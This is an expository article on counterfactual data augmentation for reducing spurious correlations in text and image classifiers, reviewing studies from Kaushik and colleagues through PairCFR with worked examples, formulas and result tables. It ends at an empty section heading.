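# Counterfactual data augmentation as a way of making synthetic training environments

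## What a counterfactual example is and why it can replace a new environment

Counterfactual data augmentation is a way of preparing training data for machine-learning models. A human or automatic editor copies an existing training example, changes only one chosen feature, and adds the edited copy to the training set with whatever label is now correct. Researchers use the method to counter a common problem, in which a model can score well by relying on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data, but then fails on data where the two don't occur together.

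In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained a support vector machine (a simple linear classifier, working here on weighted word counts) to label film reviews as positive or negative, using about 1,700 IMDb reviews split evenly between the two. "Horror" was one of the words that pushed the classifier hardest towards "negative", and "romantic" was one of those that pushed it towards "positive", though neither word gives an opinion of a film. Crowd workers then rewrote each review so that the opposite label applied, with instructions to change nothing unnecessary. The classifier labelled 80.0% of the original test reviews correctly but only 51.0% of the rewritten ones, about the same as random guessing.

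### Why more reviews of the same kind do not help

The same experiment also tested larger samples. Training on 3,400 original reviews raised accuracy on the rewritten reviews to 54.3%, and training on 19,000 raised it to 60.9%. Combining 1,700 originals with their 1,700 rewritten copies was much more effective, raising accuracy to 87.3%. Part of that gain came from familiarity with the crowd workers' habits, since the same pool of workers wrote the test copies. On reviews and posts from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, the mixture beat an equal number of originals by only 2 to 6 points.

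Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give the arithmetic behind this. Suppose that horror reviews in the world at large split evenly between good and bad, but that whatever process fills the dataset throws out a positive horror review with probability *r*. The share of negative reviews among the horror reviews that remain is then

$$\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If *r* is 0.75, the share is 80%. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset. Adding reviews only reduces the random error around 80%, which makes the false pattern more statistically significant. Gardner and colleagues offer the rejection step as a rough model of how bias affects a dataset, and do not claim that people choose reviews this way.

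Standard training then picks the model with the lowest average error over all the training examples, a rule called empirical risk minimization. The model gives weight to "horror" because guessing "negative" when the word appears is right four times in five, which lowers the average error.

### Spurious features, causal features and environments

"Horror" is a spurious feature, meaning a property of the input that correlates with the label in training but does not determine it, so the link can break elsewhere. A phrase like "thoroughly mind-numbing" is much closer to a causal feature, whose relation to the correct label stays the same wherever the data come from. (Some papers say "robust feature". "Causal" is a little loose here, since a reviewer's opinion causes the words and not the other way round.) Kaushik and colleagues propose a test by intervention, in which a feature's link with the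 label is spurious if changing the feature would not change which label applies. For example, a scathing review is still scathing if "horror" is replaced with "romantic".

Word counts alone cannot show which correlations between words and labels are spurious. Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, even the one between "amazing" and praise, because "amazing" can appear in a negation or a sarcastic aside. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, responds with a toy grammar in which a word correlates with the label even though changing the word would never change the label, and a word that does affect the label may not correlate with it at all. Almost every word correlates with the label to some degree, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are dangerous.

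Data from a different environment would expose "horror" as a spurious feature. An environment is a source of data. Causal features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, but spurious features may not. For example, "horror" may relate to the label differently on a forum for horror fans than on a general film site. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of a model that predicts diagnoses from patient records. If some hospitals see more of the disease, the model will pick up each hospital's writing style, even though style does not help predict the diagnosis within any one hospital.

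Environments are useful here only if the misleading correlation varies between them. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with green pasture behind the cow in 80% of the photographs from one and 90% from the other. That difference is evidence that pasture is an unreliable cue. Two random halves of one dataset would have about the same percentage, and shuffling the two countries' photographs together, which is common practice, removes the difference.

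### Interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model sets out what an edit is supposed to imitate. It is a list of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from its direct causes and some random noise. For the film reviews a small version has two chains that start and end in the same place:

- site → genre → genre words → review text
- site → verdict → judging words → review text

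The site influences both which genres people review and how harsh they are. Genre and verdict are therefore correlated in the data, although neither causes the other. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) gives the same causal graph for animals and landscapes, with the country of the photograph as the common cause.

An intervention replaces one of the equations. If a magazine assigned genres to its critics at random, the arrow from site to genre would disappear, and the word "horror" would not help predict the verdict in the reviews that followed. Those would be new reviews of other films, whereas a counterfactual concerns a review that already exists. It describes what the same reviewer, with the same verdict and habits, would have written if the film had been a romance. The standard calculation, which Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) set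 out in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, is to infer from the text what the unseen circumstances probably were, make the change in the model, and then work out the new text with those circumstances held fixed.

The inference step is easy to get wrong. Mouli and colleagues give the example of a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of how the reviewer feels about the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and one is sarcastic. A positive-sounding review probably comes from a straightforward reviewer who liked the product, so the counterfactual copy, in which the reviewer disliked it, sounds negative. But the review may also come from a sarcastic reviewer who disliked the product, in which case the copy would sound neutral. An editor who considers only the more likely reviewer never produces the neutral copy, so the classifier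 may still treat neutral reviews differently.

Interventions and environments are closely tied. Arjovsky and colleagues define the set of possible environments as whatever valid interventions can produce, where a valid intervention leaves the expected label, given its direct causes, unchanged. So anything that imitates such an intervention imitates a new environment. To change the landscape behind a cow for real, as Ilse and colleagues put it, someone would have to move the cow to a desert. Editing the picture is cheaper, and it will do provided that the edited picture matches what the real change would have produced:

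$$\mathrm{aug}(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(\mathrm{do}(h_d), h_y)$$

Here *f* is the process that turns features into an image or text. The features *h_d* depend on the environment (landscape, genre words), and the features *h_y* depend on the label. The term "aug" denotes an edit to the finished example, and "do" denotes an intervention made before the example is generated. Each edited copy is a counterfactual, and many varied copies together approximate the data that the intervention would have produced.

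Some evidence suggests that altered copies of the same example are more useful for training than fresh synthetic examples. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) describes a generator that builds images from separately controlled factors. The paper compares training classifiers on several images from each random draw, with the factors varied, to training them on only one image per draw. Using several related images produced better classifiers, possibly because it made the training signal more stable, though this is only a hypothesis.

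### Keeping only what predicts equally well everywhere

Invariant learning trains a model to keep the features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment and discard the rest. It relies on the assumption in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) that if a set of variables causes an outcome, the distribution of the outcome given those variables is the same in every environment, however much the variables themselves change.

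Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate it with three variables, where X₁ causes Y and Y in turn causes X₂. The noise in the first two has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression of Y on both variables puts a weight of about 0.91 on X₂ in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and almost nothing on the real cause. It predicts well until something disturbs X₂. A regression on X₁ alone gives a weight of exactly 1 in both, and that constancy is the mark to look for. Their method, invariant risk minimization, looks for it in data such as images, where nobody has listed the variables in advance:

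$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

The representation Φ turns a raw input into features, the classifier *w* turns those features into a prediction, and *w* ∘ Φ is the two in sequence. *R^e* is the average error in environment *e*, and 𝓔_tr is the set of training environments. The left half minimises total error across those environments. The condition on the right requires *w* to be the best possible classifier for those features in each environment separately, so that no other classifier *w̄* has a lower error in any of them. Suppose Φ keeps the word "horror". The best classifier for a general site then counts the word against a film, while the best one for a fans' forum counts it in favour. No single *w* can be best in both, so Φ has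 to drop the word.

The formula is appealing but has been hard to rely on. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which the method selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse, and adds that a truly invariant predictor may not look invariant on a finite sample. The method also needs environments that someone has collected and kept separate.

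### How edited copies break the correlation

Suppose there are 200 reviews, 100 of horror films and 100 of romances, with the 80% bias from before. The editor copies each review once, changing "horror" to "romantic" or the reverse, without changing the opinion or the label.

| | Originals: negative | Originals: positive | Copies: negative | Copies: positive | All: negative | All: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
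| "Horror" | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| "Romantic" | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The columns for the copies show data that a forum of horror fans might have supplied, and in the pooled data the genre word is uninformative about the label. Ordinary training, which minimizes average error, is therefore enough to keep the model from relying on this one feature. Most collected environments don't cancel the correlation when pooled. Combining equal numbers of cows from the 80% country and the 90% country still leaves 85% of them on grass, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues need a special objective.

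Balance depends on the ratio of copies to originals. If the editor copies only a tenth of the reviews, in the same mix, horror reviews come out at 82 negative to 28 positive, still 75% negative. Kaushik and colleagues saw something similar when they added their 1,700 rewritten reviews to 19,000 originals. The linear classifier scored 76.2% on rewritten reviews, compared with 87.3% when it was trained on equal numbers of each. Training on the copies alone doesn't work either, because their bias runs the other way. The same classifier, trained only on rewritten reviews, scored 91.2% on rewritten reviews and 58.3% on originals.

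Edited copies also differ from a collected environment because only the features the editor chooses vary. Counting the word "horror" would not reveal this difference. "Script" and "minutes" were also associated with negative reviews in the IMDb data, and swapping genre words leaves both just as misleading. Reviews from a real fans' forum would probably have changed those associations, along with much else that nobody had thought to list. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that, with their own method, there is usually no way in practice to check that the edits reach every feature that depends on the environment.

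### Edits that keep the label and edits that flip it

Swapping "horror" for "romantic" is a label-preserving edit, which changes a spurious feature and keeps the label. "This horror film bored me" becomes "This romantic film bored me", and both are negative. The pair shows directly which difference should not matter, and a trainer can penalise the model for any gap between its two predictions. Some work treats such copies as environments. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) lists eight "environments" for classifying the sentiment of short texts. Each is a type of paraphrase, such as a shift into social-media style, that targets a particular surface feature. The paper discards any variant whose label no longer fits.

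A label-flipping edit changes a causal feature just enough to change the correct label. For example, "This horror film bored me" (negative) becomes "This horror film gripped me" (positive). Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers make such edits by hand. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) automates them by replacing likely causal words with their antonyms and assigning the opposite label. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) applies both designs to images. It starts from human markings of the part of the picture responsible for the label, then alters that part to remove the label and alters the rest to keep it.

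If editors flip the label of all 200 reviews, the table of counts comes out exactly as before. But while a label-preserving edit deals only with the feature it names, a label-flipping edit separates the label from everything the editor left unchanged, including "script" and "minutes", without anyone having to name them. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, prove that if the edits change all the causal features and only those, the best-fitting linear model gives the spurious features zero weight. If the editors overlook a causal feature, it stays the same while the label flips, so training can't distinguish it from a spurious feature like "horror". In their simplified setting, when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the causal signal, a model trained on the edits can end up further from the ideal than one trained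 without them.

Label-preserving edits are limited by their coverage, which is the share of the spurious features a model could use that the edits vary. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) points out that pairs are finite and noisy, and can miss variation that matters. On a dataset of car pictures, its method did better with a combination of pairs that varied the background and pairs that varied a nearby object than with either kind alone. How many features can a set of edits cover when a review has thousands of candidates and an editor can name perhaps a dozen? And can the same method work on the goals of AI systems, where it would have to rule out a proxy goal that leads to nearly the right behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere?

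## Choosing which features to vary and whether the label should change

The data alone cannot show which features are spurious, so an editor needs some prior knowledge of the task. *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data* (Bai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts this knowledge into four levels.

| Level | What someone knows beforehand | Example | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | An exact rule | The symmetries of a molecule | Build the rule into the model |
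| 2 | Which features are irrelevant | Hospital equipment visible in an X-ray has no bearing on whether the patient has cancer | Edit examples |
| 1 | That two sources differ only in irrelevant ways | Two similar microscopes | Record the same specimen with both |
| 0 | Nothing | None | Nothing |

Editing belongs mainly at level 2. At level 1 nobody has to name a feature, because any difference between two images of the same specimen must come from the microscopes. Bai and colleagues argue that collecting such pairs is easier than defining every spurious feature, just as labeling pictures of dogs is easier than defining a dog. Their training method, which makes a model give both members of a pair the same prediction, is meant for levels 1 and 2.

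To explain why level 0 is hopeless, they use a chain of three variables, z₁ → y → z₂, where y is the label and only z₁ relates to it in the same way everywhere. Suppose y is pneumonia, z₁ is damp housing and z₂ is a prescription for antibiotics. Both z₁ and z₂ help predict the disease, and the prescription probably predicts it better, so a model will rely mostly on that. It will then fail at a hospital with a different prescribing policy. Nothing in the first hospital's records gives a warning, because the reversed chain, z₂ → y → z₁, can produce exactly the same data:

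$$p(z_1)\,p(y \mid z_1)\,p(z_2 \mid y) = p(z_2)\,p(y \mid z_2)\,p(z_1 \mid y)$$

Someone has to know that doctors prescribe antibiotics because of pneumonia.

### Two rules for edits that keep the label

Even an expert needs a rule for which features an edit may change while the label stays the same. Two published rules seem to contradict each other. Ilse and colleagues recommend editing only non-descendants of the label, features that the label does not cause, directly or indirectly. Bai and colleagues allow edits only to non-ancestors of the label, features that do not cause it.

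The rules differ because the papers assume opposite causal directions. In Ilse and colleagues' example of cows and camels, the species is the label, and it causes the animal's shape. The editor may change the landscape, which species does not cause, but must keep the shape. Bai and colleagues' rule would wrongly let the editor change the shape, because shape does not cause species, and the picture might then no longer show a cow.

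Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has the opposite structure. Digits from 0 to 4 get one label and digits from 5 to 9 get the other, but a quarter of the labels are then flipped at random. Each digit is coloured red or green according to its final label, except that 20% of the digits in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment get the wrong colour. The digit therefore affects the label, and the label affects the colour. Bai and colleagues' rule correctly allows the editor to change the colour but not the digit. Ilse and colleagues' rule, taken literally, would protect the colour and allow the editor to change the digit.

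Ilse and colleagues also tested their method on this dataset, and they did edit the colour. They acknowledge that the causal graph differs slightly from their usual one but think their reasoning still holds. Randomly changing hue and position raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 74.1%, close to the 75% ceiling set by the flipped labels. Under both rules, the editor leaves alone the features that will keep their relation to the label elsewhere, which are the label's effects in the cow example and its causes in the digit example. Both rules allow edits to a feature that is neither cause nor effect, such as the landscape.

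With text, the causal direction is often open to interpretation. Eisenstein points out that a writer may have had the label in mind before writing, or an annotator may have chosen the label after reading the text. The direction makes little difference for genre words, which neither cause the verdict nor result from it. But suppose a site prints a "Recommended" banner above every positive review. If the verdict comes first, it causes both the banner and the judging words, and Ilse and colleagues' rule would protect both from being varied, even though other sites have no banner. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) adds that the true causal structure affects which training techniques will make a model ignore a feature, and what follows if they succeed.

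An edit can hurt accuracy even when it leaves the correct label unchanged. An upside-down horse is still a horse, yet random rotation hurt accuracy on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Ilse and colleagues suggest that animals and people are usually upright, so orientation helps to identify them, and rotation removes that information. Average accuracy on PACS was 58.8% when they applied every edit on their list, compared with 74.9% when they applied only a selection.

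### Finding candidate features

Ilse and colleagues automated the choice of which features to vary. For each of ten common image edits, including rotation and brightness changes, they trained a classifier to predict which source an image came from, then kept the edits that made the source hardest to predict. On digits rotated by a different angle in each source, the procedure selected rotation, and average accuracy on unseen angles rose from 85.7% to 95.9%. On PACS, it selected four colour edits.

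The procedure needs level 1 knowledge, because it assumes that whatever identifies the source is irrelevant. It also can't detect when an edit damages causal features. Some damage may be tolerable. In a synthetic test with five spurious and five causal features, adding noise to at least three of the spurious ones reduced the error even when some causal features also received noise.

For text, Wang and Culotta look for causal words by matching documents. If "this was a free book that sounded boring to me" is negative and a nearly identical sentence with "interesting" instead of "boring" is positive, then "boring" is probably causal. A small dataset may contain no such match for many causal words, but most of the words the method finds are causal.

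*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead automates the search for spurious features. Its main test uses MNLI, a natural language inference dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The search has five steps.

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but seem inessential to the task. It writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false, such as a check for "never", "no" or "not" in the hypothesis. On 5,000 examples this produced 625 candidates.
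2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites any code that fails. Removing faulty code and duplicates left 172 patterns.
3. The program runs every pattern on all the examples and keeps those that correlate with a label, provided the correlation also appears in examples held back for the purpose. It ranks the survivors and keeps ten.
4. The program then turns to the classifier under test and looks at examples where a pattern points to the wrong label. A pattern goes forward if the classifier chooses that wrong label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
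5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the label. The Python code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the label without seeing the intended one. The classifier counts as depending on the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models they had fine-tuned on MNLI. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The largest effect came from removing an overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis, which lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 points. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. Researchers had already found both biases by hand, and the search found them again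 for less than $10 in model fees.

One pattern, a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis, failed on both classifiers despite having the strongest correlation with its label. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a classifier may ignore a strong correlation in its training data. But the evidence is thin, because the test used only 27 pairs and had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The average fall was 7.4 points, similar to the fall for negation, so the classifiers may depend on this pattern after all.

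A larger problem is that the edits test whether a classifier depends on a feature, but not whether it should. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" had by far the biggest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by 67 points. These words surely help make a comment toxic, yet the program lists them as spurious. In the first step, GPT-4o judges which patterns are irrelevant, so this is still level 2 knowledge, with a language model as the expert. The results for film reviews are more reassuring. The program tested 13 patterns made of words like "terrible" and "superb", and none passed the final step, because predictions barely changed when a rewrite expressed the same opinion in other words.

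Ravuru and Srivastava then used the Python tests to sort the training data by pattern and label, and retrained the classifiers on balanced groups. On CivilComments, BERT's accuracy on the combination of label and demographic group it classified least accurately rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work that relied on hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. A simpler search for the ten words most typical of a label found only insults and reached 64.8%, while the UNMASK patterns identified six of the eight demographic groups in the dataset. With a different retraining method, the word list did better, reaching 69.3% against 66.0% for the UNMASK patterns. Neither search can find features such as topic or style, which are hard to express as a line of code.

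They did not train on the edited examples themselves. One reason they give is Joshi and He's evidence that training on edits can introduce its own distortions.

### Label-flipping edits that miss a causal feature

Joshi and He's evidence begins with a linear model. The label *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has causal features *x_r* and spurious features *x_s*, which vary normally around averages that depend on the label:

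$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\ \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\ \sigma_s^2 I)$$

The two kinds of feature play the same role in these formulas, so a least-squares model trained on the original data uses both. A complete edit shifts the causal features by −2*y*μ_r, which carries the example to the average of the opposite class, and flips the label. The spurious features stay where they were. For label 1 they average μ_s among the originals and −μ_s among the copies, which cancels their correlation with the label. The best-fitting weights are then

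$$\hat{w}_c = [\Sigma_r^{-1}\mu_r,\ 0]$$

where Σ_r is the covariance matrix of the causal features. This is the invariant predictor, the model that ignores spurious features altogether. Crome, a 2025 method for training reward models (models that score the answers of other AI systems), edits only causal features so that nobody has to name the spurious ones.

If the editor changes only some of the causal features, *x_r1*, and overlooks the rest, *x_r2*, the same cancellation gives *x_r2* zero weight. Joshi and He ask when this is worse than not editing at all. They assume that all variances are 1, that μ_r and μ_s have length 1, that the features are independent given the label, and that data are unlimited. At test time, the spurious features are unrelated to the label. They measure error as the average squared gap between a model's output and the invariant predictor's.

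Without edits the error is 1/6. For incomplete edits, let *a* be the squared length of the average of the edited features, ‖μ_r1‖², which runs from 0 (no causal features edited) to 1 (all edited). The published result is

$$\ell(\hat{w}_{inc}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{1+a} - a$$

which exceeds 1/6 when *a* is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767 (the 77% mentioned earlier).

The proof contains a slip that makes the edits look worse than they are. Edited and unedited causal features both depend on the label, so they are correlated with each other, and one step of the proof omits that correlation. Restoring it gives

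$$\ell(\hat{w}_{inc}) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{a}{1+a}$$

which exceeds 1/6 only when *a* is below 0.5. On these assumptions, an editor has to miss more than half of the causal signal, and not just a quarter of it, before the edits do more harm than good. Joshi and He's main point still holds, since missing enough of the signal makes the edits worse than none.

### Which kinds of edit carry over to others

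Joshi and He looked for the same effect in human edits to SNLI, another inference dataset. If the premise is about two children eating pizza and the hypothesis is that two children are eating something, an editor can turn entailment into contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". A model trained only on the verb change may learn to ignore numbers.

They sorted the edits by type. "Lexical" edits replace a few words with others of the same part of speech, and "resemantic" edits replace short phrases. The other types insert words, delete words, change a quantity or change a negation. They then trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 copies with a single type of edit, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives the percentage accuracy on each type of edit.

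| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insert edits | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical or insert edits helped with edits of the same type and mostly hurt with other types. Training on resemantic edits transferred better, perhaps because replacing a phrase can make many of the same changes as the narrower types.

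Some of these results depend on the SNLI sample. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples, models trained on lexical edits beat the baseline trained on unedited data on every type of edit, including types absent from their training data. Models trained on insert edits still did worse than the baseline on negation, scoring 57.8% against 66.8%. The harm from insert edits disappeared in larger datasets with a smaller share of edits. With 7,000 examples, a tenth of them edited, models trained on insert edits scored 80.4% on lexical tests, against 79.9% for models trained without edits.

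They found a milder version of the pattern in BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where edits made up 683 of the 9,427 training examples. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered it on lexical edits from 65.8% to 63.2%. Training on lexical edits improved accuracy on every type of edit.

The variety of edits seems to matter more than their number. With the total fixed at 1,400 SNLI examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He added more types of edit. When they collected more edits without controlling the types, the advantage over unedited data disappeared at around 2,000 examples, probably because crowd workers kept making the same few kinds of change. Edits also helped less when the starting model was stronger. With BERT, edited and unedited data gave about the same accuracy on MNLI (60.2% and 59.7%), but with RoBERTa,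 edited data gave lower accuracy (70.0% against 73.8%).

Edits can also strengthen an existing spurious correlation. Adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, and hypotheses with negation words were contradictions even more often in the edited SNLI data than in the original data. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, models trained on the edited data scored 55.7%, against 63.3% for models trained on unedited data. Pairs with heavy word overlap were also even more likely to be entailments after editing. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* warns that annotators who have to avoid negation may find another shortcut.

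### Making a model use the unedited context

Joshi and He recommend more varied edits, which cost money. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, change the training objective instead. They trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which penalises a model for giving the correct label a low probability. Take an original with label 1 and its edited copy with label 0. Both contain the same context *x_c*, but the edited part changes from *x_r* to *c_r*. A simple model computes

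$$f(\text{original}) = \sigma(w_r x_r + w_c x_c), \qquad f(\text{copy}) = \sigma(w_r c_r + w_c x_c)$$

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Changing the weight on the context, *w_c*, moves both predictions in the same direction, so it helps with one example and hurts with the other. Changing *w_r* can separate them, so training puts most of the weight on the edited words.

Qiu and colleagues add a contrastive loss, which compares the model's internal representations of different texts. For example *i* it is

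$$L_{CL} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log \frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ip}/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{s_{in}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here *p* is an example with the same label as *i*, *n* runs over the examples in the batch with a different label, *s* is the similarity between two representations, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is low when *i* resembles examples with its own label and differs from the rest. The examples with a different label include the edited copy of *i*, which shares its context. The others are mostly unrelated texts with different contexts, so representing the context can also lower the loss. The final objective is a weighted average of this loss and cross-entropy.

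The next table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on five inference test sets that differ from the SNLI training data. SBERT and T5 are also pretrained language models. Every column uses the same amount of training data, and the second column shows the better of two contrastive methods that do not use edits.

| Model | Unedited | Unedited, contrastive | Edited | Edited, contrastive (PairCFR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
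| BERT | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 55.6 |
| RoBERTa | 64.7 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
| SBERT | 50.9 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| T5 | 55.2 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 65.0 |

Combining the edits with the contrastive loss gave the best score for all four models, 1 to 3 points above the next best column. For RoBERTa, edits with the ordinary loss were worse than no edits, as Joshi and He had found, but adding the contrastive loss raised the score above the one without edits. The contrastive loss also removed some of the negation bias. On a test that adds an irrelevant phrase containing "not", RoBERTa scored 52.5% without edits, 45.8% with edits alone and 55.2% with both. BERT recovered only partly, scoring 41.0% without edits, 35.4% with edits alone and 39.2% with both.

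On sentiment, most of the benefit came from the contrastive loss rather than the edits. PairCFR beat training on the edits with the ordinary loss by about 1 to 2 points, but it beat the best contrastive method without edits by less than half a point for three of the four models.

Varied edits are still needed with the new loss. With T5, using four differently edited copies of each original instead of one raised average accuracy on the inference tests from 58.6% to 64.5%. Training on 20,000 unedited examples gave 61.2%. The extra copies also increased the training set from 3,300 examples to 8,300, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

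Qiu and colleagues used only human edits and fairly small models, and they expect edits written by language models to be noisier. Ravuru and Srivastava cite a more recent method by Jaimes (2025), which searches SNLI for suspicious word pairs and uses a language model to rewrite the premises so that the label flips. Jaimes tested it on ELECTRA-Small, which is also a small model.

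## Making counterfactual text and what models gain from it

Edited text can come from human editors, word-swap rules, trained generators or prompted language models. Human editors are slow and expensive, but most later papers use human edits as the standard of comparison.

### Human editors

Kaushik and colleagues recruited their editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For the film reviews, they excluded the longest fifth of the IMDb training reviews, drew 2,500 from the rest and showed each one to two workers. The workers had to reverse the label, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2% and kept one revision per review. Some editors replaced adjectives or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put scare quotes around praise to make it sarcastic, an edit that a simple list of word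 swaps would not have produced.

Two editors working on the same review mostly changed different parts of it. Of the positions that either editor changed, both changed only 25.5% on average, ranging from 42% for the shortest reviews to 16% for the longest. There is usually more than one way to reverse a review's verdict, so a single edited copy may well leave some causal features unchanged.

For natural language inference, the researchers drew 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI. Workers rewrote the hypothesis with the premise fixed, and the premise with the hypothesis fixed, once for each of the two other labels, which gave four edited copies of each pair. Three other workers checked each copy, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Each revision took four or five minutes and cost $0.65, and each check cost $0.15. The whole study cost $10,778.

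On film reviews, BERT had much less to gain from the edits than the linear classifier, which had done no better than chance on rewritten reviews. Trained on the same 1,700 originals, BERT scored 87.4% on original reviews and 82.2% on rewritten ones. Adding the rewritten copies to the training data raised its score on rewritten reviews to 95.1%, while adding the same number of new originals raised it to 86.1%. On text from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, BERT scored 4 to 5 points higher when trained on the mixture than when trained on an equal number of originals. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining had already exposed it to text where the misleading patterns did not hold.

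Inference was harder for BERT. The table gives its percentage accuracy after fine-tuning on three sets of data.

| Training data | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses | All revised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

The model trained on the mixture was more accurate on the revised pairs as a whole than one trained on a set of originals 60 times as large. The advantage comes entirely from the revised premises, since the larger set gave better results on revised hypotheses. When only the premise changes, the same hypothesis appears with different labels, so a model can't guess the label from the hypothesis alone. That shortcut works well on ordinary SNLI, where a smaller neural network labelled 69% of the original pairs correctly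 from the hypotheses alone, about twice the score for always choosing the most common label. Training on the mixture reduced this to 44%.

### Scrambling the edited words

In a follow-up, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, ask why a model would use a spurious feature when a causal one is available. They consider a linear model in which a hidden factor *z* influences a causal feature *x*₁ and a spurious feature *x*₂, and only *x*₁ affects the label *y*:

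$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = ax_1 + u_y$$

The *u* terms are random noise. A least-squares fit gives *x*₂ no weight if it can observe *x*₁ exactly. Now suppose that it observes *x*₁ with a measurement error of variance *s*. If *a*, *b*, *c* and all the other variances are 1, their general result reduces to

$$\beta_1 = \frac{3}{3+2s}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{s}{3+2s}$$

With *s* = 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2. The spurious feature now helps because it carries information about *z* and therefore about the true value of *x*₁. The paper argues that a text classifier is similar because it learns an imperfect representation of the words from limited data. Adding noise to *x*₂ as well shifts weight back to the causal feature. If that noise also has variance 1, the weights become 0.625 and 0.125.

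If the editors had found the causal words, replacing those words with random ones in the training data should make a model less accurate on text from elsewhere, and replacing all the other words should make it more accurate. The researchers tested this on the 1,700 film reviews and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Words replaced | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Those the editors changed | −11 | −28.7 |
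| Linear classifier | All the others | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Those the editors changed | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | All the others | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The linear classifier behaved as predicted, even though most of each training review was now gibberish. BERT lost accuracy either way, though much less on Yelp when the edited words were left intact. The pattern disappeared when automatic methods chose the important words, using a network's attention or the sensitivity of its output to each word. Human editors seem to have identified something those methods missed.

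### Whether human edits are worth their cost

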